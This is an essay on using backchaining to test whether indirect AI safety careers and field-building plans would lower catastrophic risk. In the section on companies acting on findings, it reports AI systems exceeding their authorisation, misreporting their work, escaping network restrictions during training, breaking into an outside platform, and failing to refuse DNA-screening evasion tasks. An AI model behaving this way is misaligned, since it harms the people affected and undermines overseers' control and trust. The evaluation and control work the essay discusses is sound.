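# Backchaining from catastrophe reduction to test indirect AI safety work

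## Direct work, indirect work and reasoning backward

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, and many people who want to join it start with a plan like this one. A computer science graduate takes an online course on the risks of AI, attends two conferences over the following year to meet people who already work on the problem, and then applies for a three-month research fellowship. The plan is a normal one. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a review that Aaron Gertler wrote in April 2026 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists machine-learning classes, safety papers and research fellowships as reliable ways to explore a research career, and gives a similar sequence of study, contacts and fellowships for policy.

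Even if she finishes the course, likes the people and wins the fellowship, a catastrophe will be as likely at that point as it was before. For the risk to fall, she or somebody she has influenced must then do something that changes what an AI company builds or what a government permits, and that would not have happened without her. Backchaining tests whether such a sequence of events exists. It means starting from a specific event that would lower the risk, working out what must happen just before it, repeating this until reaching something a person could do now, and then comparing that action with the plan.

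### The basic terms

Catastrophe here means global harm caused by AI, with human extinction as the worst case. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, writes that her grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving exists, roughly, to increase the number of talented people trying to prevent "unprecedented, globally catastrophic events". 80,000 Hours likewise uses "AI safety" only for work on catastrophic risk, technical or not. Many researchers also use the phrase for work on biased or abusive systems, and some of the disagreements below come from this difference in usage.

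Direct work is work whose own output could change a decision, system or rule that affects the risk. An engineer who designs a monitor for a company to run on its models does direct work, and so does an aide who drafts a clause of an AI bill. The monitor is still direct work if no company installs it, even though it failed to reduce the risk. Indirect work can reduce the risk only through later work, by the same person or by others, and an argument for doing it is called a second-order justification. The graduate's course is upskilling, which means gaining the knowledge or credentials that later safety work needs. Going to conferences is networking, because she meets people who may later offer her a job, collaborate with her or listen to her ideas. The people who run the course and the fellowship are doing field-building, also called capacity-building. They recruit, train, fund or connect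 others so that more or better safety work gets done.

Direct and indirect work are hard to separate in practice. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed. Its review credits the bill with starting a wide public debate and says it was probably many policymakers' first contact with the subject. Similarly, a professor who spends most of her week on research may also train dozens of students. When testing a plan, whether a piece of work counts as direct depends on which effect the person is relying on to justify it.

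Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If the graduate gets the last place on the fellowship, and the runner-up would have done the same research equally well, her counterfactual impact through that research is close to nil, however good the research is. The runner-up may do something else useful instead, which makes the graduate's overall impact harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours argues that counterfactual impact in hiring is often larger than this example suggests. It says that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer is looking for, and the best candidate may be much better than the second. The graduate's impact therefore depends on whether she is much better than the other candidates or one of several who would do the work about equally well, which is hard for her to judge.

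### Why a second-order justification can be sound, and why it is hard to check

People have to learn a subject before they can contribute to it, so a rule against indirect work would be absurd. Bergal collected career histories in which this kind of preparation led to direct work. In one, someone gave Marius Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, in his first week of university in 2015. To prepare for safety work, he took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, then a master's in machine learning, and started a PhD. A grant in 2022 let him begin research on the side. In early 2023 he joined MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, and came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. He thought nobody was building tests for this, so he founded Apollo, an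 organisation that does.

That is about eight years from the book to the organisation, and for most of them there was no safety output to inspect. Anyone reviewing the plan in 2020 would have found a student with good grades and good intentions, just as they would have with someone who never got any further. Bergal picked her cases from people whose work she already rated highly, so they show that the route exists but give little evidence of how many people started on it and ended up elsewhere. Hobbhahn's chain is also unfinished, because a test for deception lowers the risk only if a company or regulator acts on the result.

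Other chains are longer. Ryan Kidd, another of Bergal's cases, took an introductory safety course and then the pilot round of MATS. He sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and has co-led it since late 2022. His training led to more indirect work, and any reduction in risk has to come through the researchers MATS trains, which adds at least one more link that somebody would have to check. This is no objection to what he did. Bergal thinks such work is underrated, and she makes a serious multiplier argument that bringing in another person can achieve more than working alone.

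80,000 Hours lists "fast, concrete feedback" among the attractions of field-building, because organisers can survey participants and use the answers to improve the next round. It also warns in the same review that the work has an impact "you may never fully see". Both remarks are right, but they concern opposite ends of the chain from a course to a safer world. Participants can report on the last day whether the course was clear and whether they now mean to change career, but not whether it made the world safer. Organisers can measure attendance, satisfaction and job placements within months, while the reduction in risk that these stand for comes years later, if at all. If no catastrophe happens, that alone does not show whose work prevented it, or whether one was on the way.

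In a comment on Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, a user called MathiasKB described leaving a well-paid job to become a policy trainee working on AI in the European Parliament. In hindsight, MathiasKB's motive had been to do something that looked like contributing to AI safety, with only a strained idea of how the work would lead to safer systems. Most of the people MathiasKB then met in AI policy seemed to be making the same mistake. They justified their work by its second-order benefits, such as building the field, shaping norms and gaining positions of influence. MathiasKB granted that such benefits are real, but wanted people to be very sceptical of any project whose first-order effects look unpromising.

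Another reader, TW123, thought that people already applied this suspicion too freely. TW123 argued that second-order effects are often very large, and that some AI safety research at the time depended on money from a billionaire who had started a cryptocurrency exchange in order to earn money to give away. The exchange was almost certainly FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, so the example now also supports the suspicion. The two disagree about how much doubt an indirect plan deserves before anyone has looked at its details, and neither offers a way to examine those details.

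### Safetywashing

Scholl's title, "Safetywashing", is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it does little or nothing to reduce the risk. Scholl proposed the word in 2022, though a reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using it in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) is mainly about companies. A firm might choose whichever idea of safety is cheapest for it, or set up a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. Vaintrob worried partly about a false sense of security, since people who believe that others are handling the problem prepare less for it. A firm that already has a reputation for safety also has less reason to do the costly work.

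None of this requires anyone to lie. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that developers use to gauge how well a model satisfies human preferences. The ability tests correlate with one another at only 67.5% on average. A developer who only trains a bigger model can therefore expect a better "alignment" result and sincerely report it as progress on safety. This is a measurable case of the counterfactual problem, because the score would have risen without any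 safety work. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

The charge of safetywashing also has a weakness, which a commenter raised with Vaintrob. An outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions or see how a farm treats its hens, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people may use the word to attack anyone with a different theory. The commenter described a researcher who finds the arguments for human extinction flimsy and works on nearer dangers, such as faulty medical diagnosis. That researcher is trying to make AI safer but could still be accused of safetywashing. Vaintrob conceded the point but doubted that the right approach to food or the climate is so well known. It seems to follow that an accuser, like the person with the plan, should explain what would lower the risk.

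### Where backchaining comes from

The term comes from computing, where backward chaining is a procedure for answering questions from rules. A program might be given some if-then rules, a few facts, and the goal of deciding whether a pet called Fritz is green. It searches for a rule whose conclusion matches the goal and finds "if X is a frog, then X is green", so its new goal is to decide whether Fritz is a frog. By a second rule, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog. The facts include that Fritz does both, so the answer is yes. Forward chaining instead starts from the facts and applies the rules to derive what follows. Planning programs can also search backward, from the state they have to reach to an action that would produce it, and then to whatever that action requires.

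When a person uses the method to plan a career, each step has only some probability of happening, whereas the rules about Fritz always hold. The person can also make up a missing rule, while a program that finds no matching rule stops and reports failure.

Aaron Swartz, the programmer and political activist, is often cited on backchaining in human plans, though he wrote of working backward and didn't use the word backchaining. In *A Theory of Change* (2008), he complained that most campaigning groups have a couple of steps at the beginning (write to your congressman, send a letter to the paper) and a couple at the end (switch to alternative energy, prevent global warming), and seem to expect "some kind of miracle" in between.

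Two years later, Swartz put the contrast in its usual form in *Theory of Change* (2010). His example is wanting a smaller defence budget. Most people start from what they already know how to do and apply it to defence. A blogger writes a post, a professional writer writes a book, and an academic writes some papers. Swartz called this a theory of action, and people in AI safety would call it forward-chaining. Someone with a theory of change starts from the smaller budget and keeps asking how, concretely, to achieve that.

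Swartz worked through this as a conversation with an audience. The defence budget shrinks if Congress authorises less for next year, which takes a majority in the House and the Senate and the President's signature. Swartz named three things that move politicians: their own view of what is right, the wish for re-election, and peer pressure. Each suggests a different approach, and he followed the first. A politician's beliefs are hard to change, so the task is to show that a smaller defence budget would serve the beliefs the politician already has. Someone in the audience probably couldn't do that by stopping Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, in a hallway, because she would have no reason to trust a stranger. The next step is therefore to find the people politicians do trust and work out what persuades those people. Somebody also has to write a measure, get it introduced and hold the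 votes together, since politicians who like the general idea may still object to the specific text.

Swartz stopped there, before reaching a step that anyone in the audience could take the next morning, and admitted that getting that far could take a while. But the exercise had already shown a weakness in the first plan, because a blog post that only the blogger's friends read does not contribute to any of these steps unless one of those friends is someone a politician trusts.

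Swartz had picked up the phrase in the nonprofit world, where it names a standard planning document. Bridgespan's *Theory of Change* (2016) briefly defines it for donors as beginning with the change you want, working backward through everything that has to happen, and identifying the people involved, what each must do and why they are likely to do it. The hallway conversation failed on that last requirement. More generally, a theory of change is any explicit account of how an activity is supposed to produce its result, and backchaining is one way to develop such an account. The term "backchaining" has also spread to technical research. Ren and colleagues describe alignment theory as an approach that "backchains from high-level risks" to machine-learning problems small enough to study. They criticize it because they think its verbal arguments are an unreliable guide to what is distinctively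 safety work.

Two comments under Swartz's 2010 post help explain how to use the method as a test. Swartz had closed with a second example, his wish to write a bestseller. Seth Finkelstein objected that reasoning backward might end in "you can't do it", or in the discovery that nobody knows how, which is a real gap for someone hoping for a recipe. Warren Yoder, who worked in the nonprofit world, remarked that Swartz used a theory of change to find the components of success, while Yoder used it to find the point of failure. Testing indirect AI safety work is closer to Yoder's use, because the plan already exists and the purpose is to find where it fails, if it does.

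### The two questions

The first step in the test is to check whether any chain connects the plan to an endpoint, meaning a specific event or change, with a named actor, that would lower the probability of catastrophe. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* (2026) requires only one concrete scenario. The scenario isn't expected to come true as written, because every added detail makes it less likely, but being unable to imagine even one is a very bad sign about the plan. The author acknowledges that sometimes the work does not lead to such an endpoint, and warns against inventing a plausible story to avoid admitting it.

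If a chain exists, the second question is how strong it is. Each link has its own probability, given the links before it, and these probabilities multiply, so four links at 80% each leave about a 41% chance that the whole chain holds. The plan also has to make a difference to the links, because a link that would have happened anyway helps the chain hold but isn't part of the plan's impact. For the graduate, the links might run from the course to the fellowship, then to a job at an AI company, and then to a piece of work that the company adopts. She can sketch this chain in an afternoon, but estimating the probabilities realistically takes evidence about what happened to people who made similar plans.

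She needs an endpoint before she can start on either question, and "AI goes well" doesn't work as one because it doesn't identify who has to act.

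## Choosing an endpoint that would lower the risk

One endpoint the graduate could use is an AI company's leadership deciding, before releasing its next flagship model, to hold it back until it reliably refuses to help people order dangerous DNA. This endpoint has a decision-maker, a specific decision, a deadline, and a reason to think a catastrophe is less likely afterwards, because anyone trying to build a pandemic virus loses a capable assistant. If any of these parts is missing, almost any plan can seem to lead to the endpoint.

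### What an endpoint has to contain

Naming only a company as the actor is usually too vague. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on models with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A researcher whose results convince the advisory group therefore still needs the leadership's approval. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* recounts, from memory, a report of a journalist who knew exactly which Biden official a given policy article was meant to reach. Most people can't be that precise, but they can usually be more specific than "OpenAI" or "the government".

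The actor then has to do something an outsider could later check. "OpenAI takes biological risk more seriously" fails because nobody could tell when it had happened. The endpoint can be a technical change instead of a decision, such as an inexpensive method for catching a model that sabotages its own work. But somebody has to install the method, so the plan still needs to name an actor.

The date matters because work can't influence a decision that has already been made. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Someone who was still learning to build such tests in late October could do nothing about that release. If the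 graduate is three years from a job, she needs an endpoint she can still influence then, such as a standing rule about releases.

The hardest part to get right is explaining why the endpoint would make catastrophe less likely. An endpoint can have a named actor, a clear decision and a date, and still make no difference to the risk. For example, holding back one model does little if a rival sells the same help the next week, or if the people who would misuse it could already get that help elsewhere.

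### Turning a proxy into an endpoint

People who describe indirect plans often stop at a proxy, something they want more of because they expect it to go along with lower risk. The usual proxies are the number of safety researchers, awareness and influence. Each can rise for years without any company or government acting differently. Planners can turn a proxy into an endpoint by asking what it is for until the answer includes an actor, a decision, a date and a reason.

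Suppose the graduate wants there to be more safety researchers. Those researchers could write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for doing tasks well.) The endpoint could then be that OpenAI's leadership stops a particular run because the documentation shows a danger. With that endpoint in mind, the graduate can ask whether a shortage of researchers is the obstacle, a question that's easy to miss when looking only at headcount. If the company has enough people to write the document but nobody with the authority to stop the run, training another twenty researchers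 won't help.

An advocate who wants to lower the risk by raising awareness has to specify whose awareness. *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future* traces a chain back from an international agreement not to build superintelligence to politicians, who listen to the public, who are more likely to support something they have heard about. Friends and family are members of the public, so talking to them about extinction is part of the chain. The author considers this reasoning sound but doubts that such conversations are the best use of anyone's time, and in a comment sketches a way to compare people's positions using an archery target. If the endpoint is a treaty between the US and China, the two presidents are the bullseye. Their closest advisers are one ring out, a policy writer whom those advisers read is two rings out, and each ring has perhaps five to ten times less impact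 than the one inside it. On those figures, the writer has between 25 and 100 times less impact than a president, and an advocate's family member typically has far less than the writer. The factor is a guess, but the method still requires advocates to state how far their audience is from the decision.

The same test applies to seeking influence. A person who hopes for a post in a minister's office should be able to name a decision that office will make, and also say what they would advise that the next candidate wouldn't. If they can't say how their advice would differ, they may have almost no counterfactual impact even if the job is influential.

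### The unreasonably specific story

The same author wants to lower the odds that humanity wipes itself out with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. The author sees two "critical paths" to this goal and starts by rejecting any plan that is unlikely to help with at least one of them. One path is to raise the chance that people build ASI safely. It includes ambitious alignment research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) and some attempts to read a model's internal workings. The other is to lower the chance that people build ASI unsafely. It includes governance and AI control, which tries to get useful work out of models that might be working against their developers.

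This filter is quick, and it removes plans related to the risk only by subject, such as a blog about new AI products. But the dinner-table conversation passes too, so the filter can't rank the plans that pass. It may also reject too much. If a present-day model helped somebody start a pandemic, that would be a catastrophe without superintelligence, and work to prevent it doesn't fit either path very naturally. The author says that readers may have critical paths of their own, and anyone who works on biological risk probably needs to add one.

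A plan that survives then needs its story, even though the details will probably be wrong. Kokotajlo had the same problem with *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year future history that he tried to make as realistic as he could. He had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted. That is a drawback in a forecast, but it hardly matters when testing a plan, because the details are there to give critics something specific to disagree with.

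In the author's shorter example, a researcher wants to make it cheaper to monitor AI models for bad behaviour. The claim that better monitoring makes AI safer is hard to dispute but gives no guidance. The specific version adds that frontier companies have to adopt the technique, so the researcher must either work at an interested company or publicise the research well enough for companies to notice. It also makes the doubtful steps easier to see, such as whether companies pay any attention to control research from outside.

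### The evaluation team, link by link

The longer example concerns a job on the team that tests a company's models for biological risk. The author calls the company OpenBrain.

An evaluation produces information and doesn't itself make a model safer. Evaluation work would therefore lower risk by helping people avoid building unsafe systems, and its value depends entirely on what somebody does with the result. This rules out a common defence of evaluation work, that knowing more about the risk is good in itself.

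Next, the result must be able to change someone's decision. The author mentions decisions about regulation and about whether to train or deploy a system that the evaluation has flagged. The story's case for joining OpenBrain depends on the company listening to its own evaluators more than to outsiders. That is plausible, since insiders see models earlier and know whom to talk to, but SecureBio's experience, described below, suggests that the difference may be too small to support that case.

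OpenBrain must also care enough about biological risk to withhold a model or slow down because of it. The evaluation has to meaningfully inform that decision, and not every good test does. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% right on a test of practical virology knowledge, against 21.6% for human experts, but an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored only about three points less, so the result was unlikely to change anyone's mind about the release. Another test in the same report, of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, did lead OpenAI to make a change.

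If all of this holds, a member of the team has a chance of finding a danger that makes OpenBrain pause and fix it. For each new evaluation, they need only ask whether it bears on the threat and could find something that would change the decision. They can recheck the earlier steps occasionally.

The author thinks the biggest assumption is that OpenBrain has a reasonable chance of responding to its evaluators' results by slowing down or adding safeguards that prevent unsafe ASI. A reader who doesn't believe that should see much less value in the job.

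### Do companies act on safety findings?

In 2026 several companies had to make this kind of choice in public, and the best-known case supports the assumption. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan after internal tests, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it described its work to users. OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*.

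So a finding from inside a company can stop a release. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold this model, since customers don't want a model that uses tools without permission and then misreports what it did. Few customers would notice that a model was too helpful to a would-be bioterrorist, so a decision to withhold it would have to rest more on the biological finding itself. OpenAI may still train later models from the same base, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026).

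The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra launched on November 17, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out in October (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That is close to one of the two faults Jain had named in September. OpenAI made the comparison with GPT-6 Astra rather than the withheld GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but OpenAI released it with a known weakness in the same area.

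When tests find a dangerous capability rather than bad behaviour, OpenAI has tended to restrict access and add safeguards. Its framework requires this for models at the "High" level, which OpenAI may not deploy until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and went ahead with the release. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a launch to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access planned within weeks.

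The SecureBio test is closest to the OpenBrain story, since it concerns biology and its result led OpenAI to change a model before release. DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's benchmarks asks an AI agent to get past that screening. OpenAI normally surrounds its models with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, while previous models tested before release had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

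Outsiders found the problem and a repair followed, but the repair was small. Every version with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the update strengthened a second barrier behind one that was already working. SecureBio considers the second barrier important because people can trick the classifiers, or OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users. It is unclear how much difference the report made. OpenAI's documentation, as thezvi quotes it, mentions adjusting what the model refuses after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), so the company may already have been working on a related problem.

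OpenAI has also stopped training, which is a bigger step than changing a model before launch. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that on September 20 a model in training got around the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the restart to October 1 and counts this as the second pause in three months, after one that followed the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These pauses are good evidence that the company will interrupt development, but weaker evidence for the evaluation team's chain, because real incidents prompted them and an evaluator hopes to find the danger before an incident. The August case is mixed, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era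 of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face attack and early evidence from testing that Astra might reach the Critical level.

By contrast, Anthropic's record shows that a company can withdraw a promise to stop before any finding tests it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a 2025 edition, listed commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies shared. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Any chain that included "Anthropic has promised to stop" lost that link. The change doesn't show that Anthropic ignores its evaluators, since no particular result was at issue. Later in the year it delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks,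 but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. So Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a pledge, but this delay can't count as a response to an evaluation unless someone shows that an evaluation led to it.

All of these delays and repairs took days or weeks, so they don't show what a company would do if its evaluators found a problem that took a year to fix while a rival was ahead. OpenAI has said that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards, according to InfoCom. The author's assumption therefore looks reasonable for quick repairs but remains open for slow ones, which are most likely to matter for superintelligence. A more defensible version of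 the OpenBrain story would aim at safeguards that work, since companies have responded that way in practice, and would treat a long halt as a separate, much less certain endpoint.

Better evidence may come from inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo, which Hobbhahn founded, as outside groups that would work within the company. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether the safeguards would detect this. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't suppress a finding merely for being unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the scheme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman,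 OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The scheme does at least make it easier for outsiders to compare what evaluators found with what OpenAI then did.

### Starting from the catastrophe

The graduate could also start with a specific story of how a catastrophe happens and look for a step that somebody could block. If every step in the story is necessary, blocking any one of them would prevent that catastrophe.

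In the pandemic example, a model helps someone who wants to cause a pandemic. The person designs an order that slips past a DNA supplier's screening, the supplier ships the material, the person assembles a virus and releases it, and the virus spreads before health authorities notice. The OpenBrain story dealt with only one of these steps, the company's decision to release the model. Describing the whole path to the disaster also brings in DNA suppliers, legislators who could make screening compulsory, and the people who run disease surveillance. Any of them might be easier to influence than an AI company in the middle of a race. People also tend to find it easier to be concrete about how something fails than about how everything turns out well, and starting from the disaster makes it harder to settle on the first promising route.

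Backchaining also works for more abstract dangers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out an argument with roughly four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals; their goals will differ from what people want; and they will end up in control of humanity's future. Capable AI is profitable, so it would be hard to keep the first claim from coming true. The second and third are less certain, so they are better places to look for ways to lower the risk, and asking why each might be true produces research questions. Does training reward goal-directed behaviour, and could developers stop a model's goals from growing in scope? Is there a goal simple enough to instil reliably that would still be safe? Debate, a training method in which models argue against each other before a judge, could be one attempt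 to answer the last question, if wanting to win debates turns out to be such a goal.

The value of preventing one specific failure depends on what would happen by default. If AI will probably go well unless that failure occurs, preventing it is valuable, much as investigating a possible fault in an aircraft is. If disaster is likely in many different ways, blocking one of them changes little, and it makes more sense to work backward from a positive reason to expect safety. The assumed story of how a catastrophe would happen can also be wrong. Someone who believes the danger comes from AIs rewriting their own code could spend years preventing that and achieve nothing if an AI can do the same damage without changing its code.

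A blocked step also doesn't specify an actor or a date. "DNA suppliers screen every order" leaves open who would make them do it, and finding out requires backchaining from the block. But backchaining alone can produce a well-specified decision that has little to do with how a catastrophe would happen, and it can leave a person fixed on a single route. It seems best to use the catastrophe story to choose what to block, then reason backward to find who could block it and by when. For the graduate, the endpoint might be a national law, in force by 2029, that requires DNA suppliers to screen every order. She would then have to work out what her course and her fellowship contribute to it.

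## Tracing an upskilling or networking plan

The graduate can backchain on one sheet of paper. She writes the endpoint at the bottom and works upward, putting each earlier step on the line above and noting beside it the person or organization that has to take it. She stops when she reaches something she could do this week. Then she marks which steps her plan covers, which ones somebody else is already working on, and which ones she can't expect anybody to take.

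Suppose she lives in the United States, where Congress would have to pass the law requiring DNA suppliers to screen every order. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts the votes in the Congress elected in November 2026, where Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat votes for the bill, its sponsors need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes normally required to get past a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If the President vetoes the bill, they need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to reach the 67 and 290 votes required to override the veto.

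Before any vote, a member has to introduce the text and a committee has to send it on. Before that, somebody has to write it and convince the member's staff that suppliers won't screen everything voluntarily. That takes evidence, such as a count of the suppliers that skip the checks. The staff are more likely to believe evidence from a research group they already know, so the graduate needs a job at such a group, which has to think she has skills it lacks. This week she could write to one of these groups and ask what work it can't find people to do.

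Her actual plan is a course, two conferences and a fellowship. The course covers AI risk in general and probably says little about DNA synthesis. The fellowship helps if her mentor works on biosecurity and might hire or recommend her. Nothing in the plan covers drafting the bill or finding the Republican votes. That is fine if a particular lobbying group is doing both, which she can find out by asking. If nobody is, her evidence won't produce the law, however good it is. She then has to change the endpoint or consider drafting the bill herself, which may be more useful than the job she was preparing for.

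It helps to write every link as a sentence with a person as its subject. "The findings feed into policy" leaves out who reads the findings and what that person does next, which are often the weakest parts of the chain.

### The links in an upskilling plan

Most upskilling plans depend on the same five steps. The person has to acquire a skill, get a role that uses it, do something in that role that the next candidate wouldn't have done, produce a useful result, and have a decision-maker act on it. People tend to plan the first two in detail, because teachers and employers give them feedback on those, and leave the other three vague.

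Competition for jobs affects both the second link and the third. 80,000 Hours reports that some safety jobs get hundreds of applicants but few who have what the employer wants. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, which created a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of the stronger candidates a newcomer competes with came through that pipeline.

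How far she got in earlier applications is better evidence of her chances than one divided by the number of applicants, since most applicants may be unsuitable. If she thinks she has a 2% chance at each of ten jobs, and the outcomes are independent, her chance of getting at least one is about 18%. The real chance is lower, because a weakness that leads one employer to reject her will probably lead others to reject her too.

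A job that is easier to get can offer a smaller chance of making a difference. If an applicant has a 20% chance of getting a job and, once hired, a 30% chance of doing something the runner-up wouldn't have done, she has a 6% chance of making a difference at that stage. She might be 60% likely to get another job but have only a 5% chance of adding something there, because the runner-up would have done nearly everything she does. Her combined chance would then be 3%. She can ask an employer how large the gap was between the last person it hired and the second choice. The answer is a better guide to her likely impact than the number of applications.

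The shortage also differs by role. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion about whether to keep training newcomers, one participant said that training programmes were redirecting much of their effort towards policy researchers, operations staff, generalists, middle managers, recruiters and communications people. Another expected donations from people at Anthropic to increase funding for safety work soon, after which good people and projects to fund would be scarce. If so, the hiring link will get easier, but this is a forecast about donors, so she shouldn't raise her estimate much until the jobs appear.

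### Putting numbers on the chain

Once the sheet has a probability beside each link, the calculation is short:

risk reduction = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × r

Each p is the probability of a link given the earlier links, and r is how much the probability of catastrophe falls if the endpoint occurs. If a plan has several separate routes, she calculates a total for each and adds them. She then subtracts the expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how much it would raise the risk.

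All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Link | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| She acquires the skill | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A research group hires her | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| She does better than her replacement would have | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| Her result bears on a decision | 0.1 | 0.0042 |
| The decision changes | 0.1 | 0.00042 |
| Fall in the probability of catastrophe if it changes | 0.001 | 0.00000042 |

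The plan lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.2 in 10 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, about eight billion people, the plan saves roughly 3,400 lives in expectation, which would be a lot for one career. But if she is too optimistic by a factor of two about all six numbers, the total is 64 times too high, so it is a poor guide to how much good she will do. It is more useful for comparing changes to the plan.

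She can add other routes and possible harms in the same units. For example, the group might turn her down, but a DNA supplier might read her count of companies that skip the checks and start screening on its own. She values this route at 0.8 in 10 million. There may also be a 5% chance that she ends up making AI models more capable and raises the risk by 2 in a million, which subtracts 1 in 10 million. The total is then 4.0 in 10 million. Adding the routes double-counts cases in which both succeed, but the overlap hardly matters with probabilities this small.

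Because the formula only multiplies, doubling any factor doubles the total. Doubling her chance of being hired helps as much as doubling the chance that her result bears on a decision, so she should work on whichever is easier to improve. The skill link can't double, because it is already 0.7 and can't go above 1. An extra year of study that raises it to 0.8 increases the total by about 14%. An afternoon's conversation with a congressional aide about what the committee still needs to know might raise the fourth link from 0.1 to 0.2, which would double the total.

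Sometimes the easiest way to deal with a link is to learn more about it. If the graduate can't tell whether the chance of changing the decision is 0.01 or 0.3, her total could be from 0.42 to 12.6 in 10 million. At the low end she should probably choose another plan, so she should ask people who have tried to change such decisions before she enrols. She has much less reason to find out whether her chance of learning the skill is 0.65 or 0.75, since she would go ahead either way.

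### Being ready in time

The table leaves out timing. If she has only a 0.5 chance of being ready before the decision, the total halves to 2.1 in 10 million. For the DNA law, 0.5 may be too high. Suppose she starts the course in January 2027, spends that year studying and going to conferences, finishes the fellowship in spring 2028 and gets a job that summer. The new Congress ends in January 2029, so she would have about six months to produce evidence for a bill that must pass both chambers.

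In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined the general question of when to prepare and when to act. He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, only to find that another danger mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

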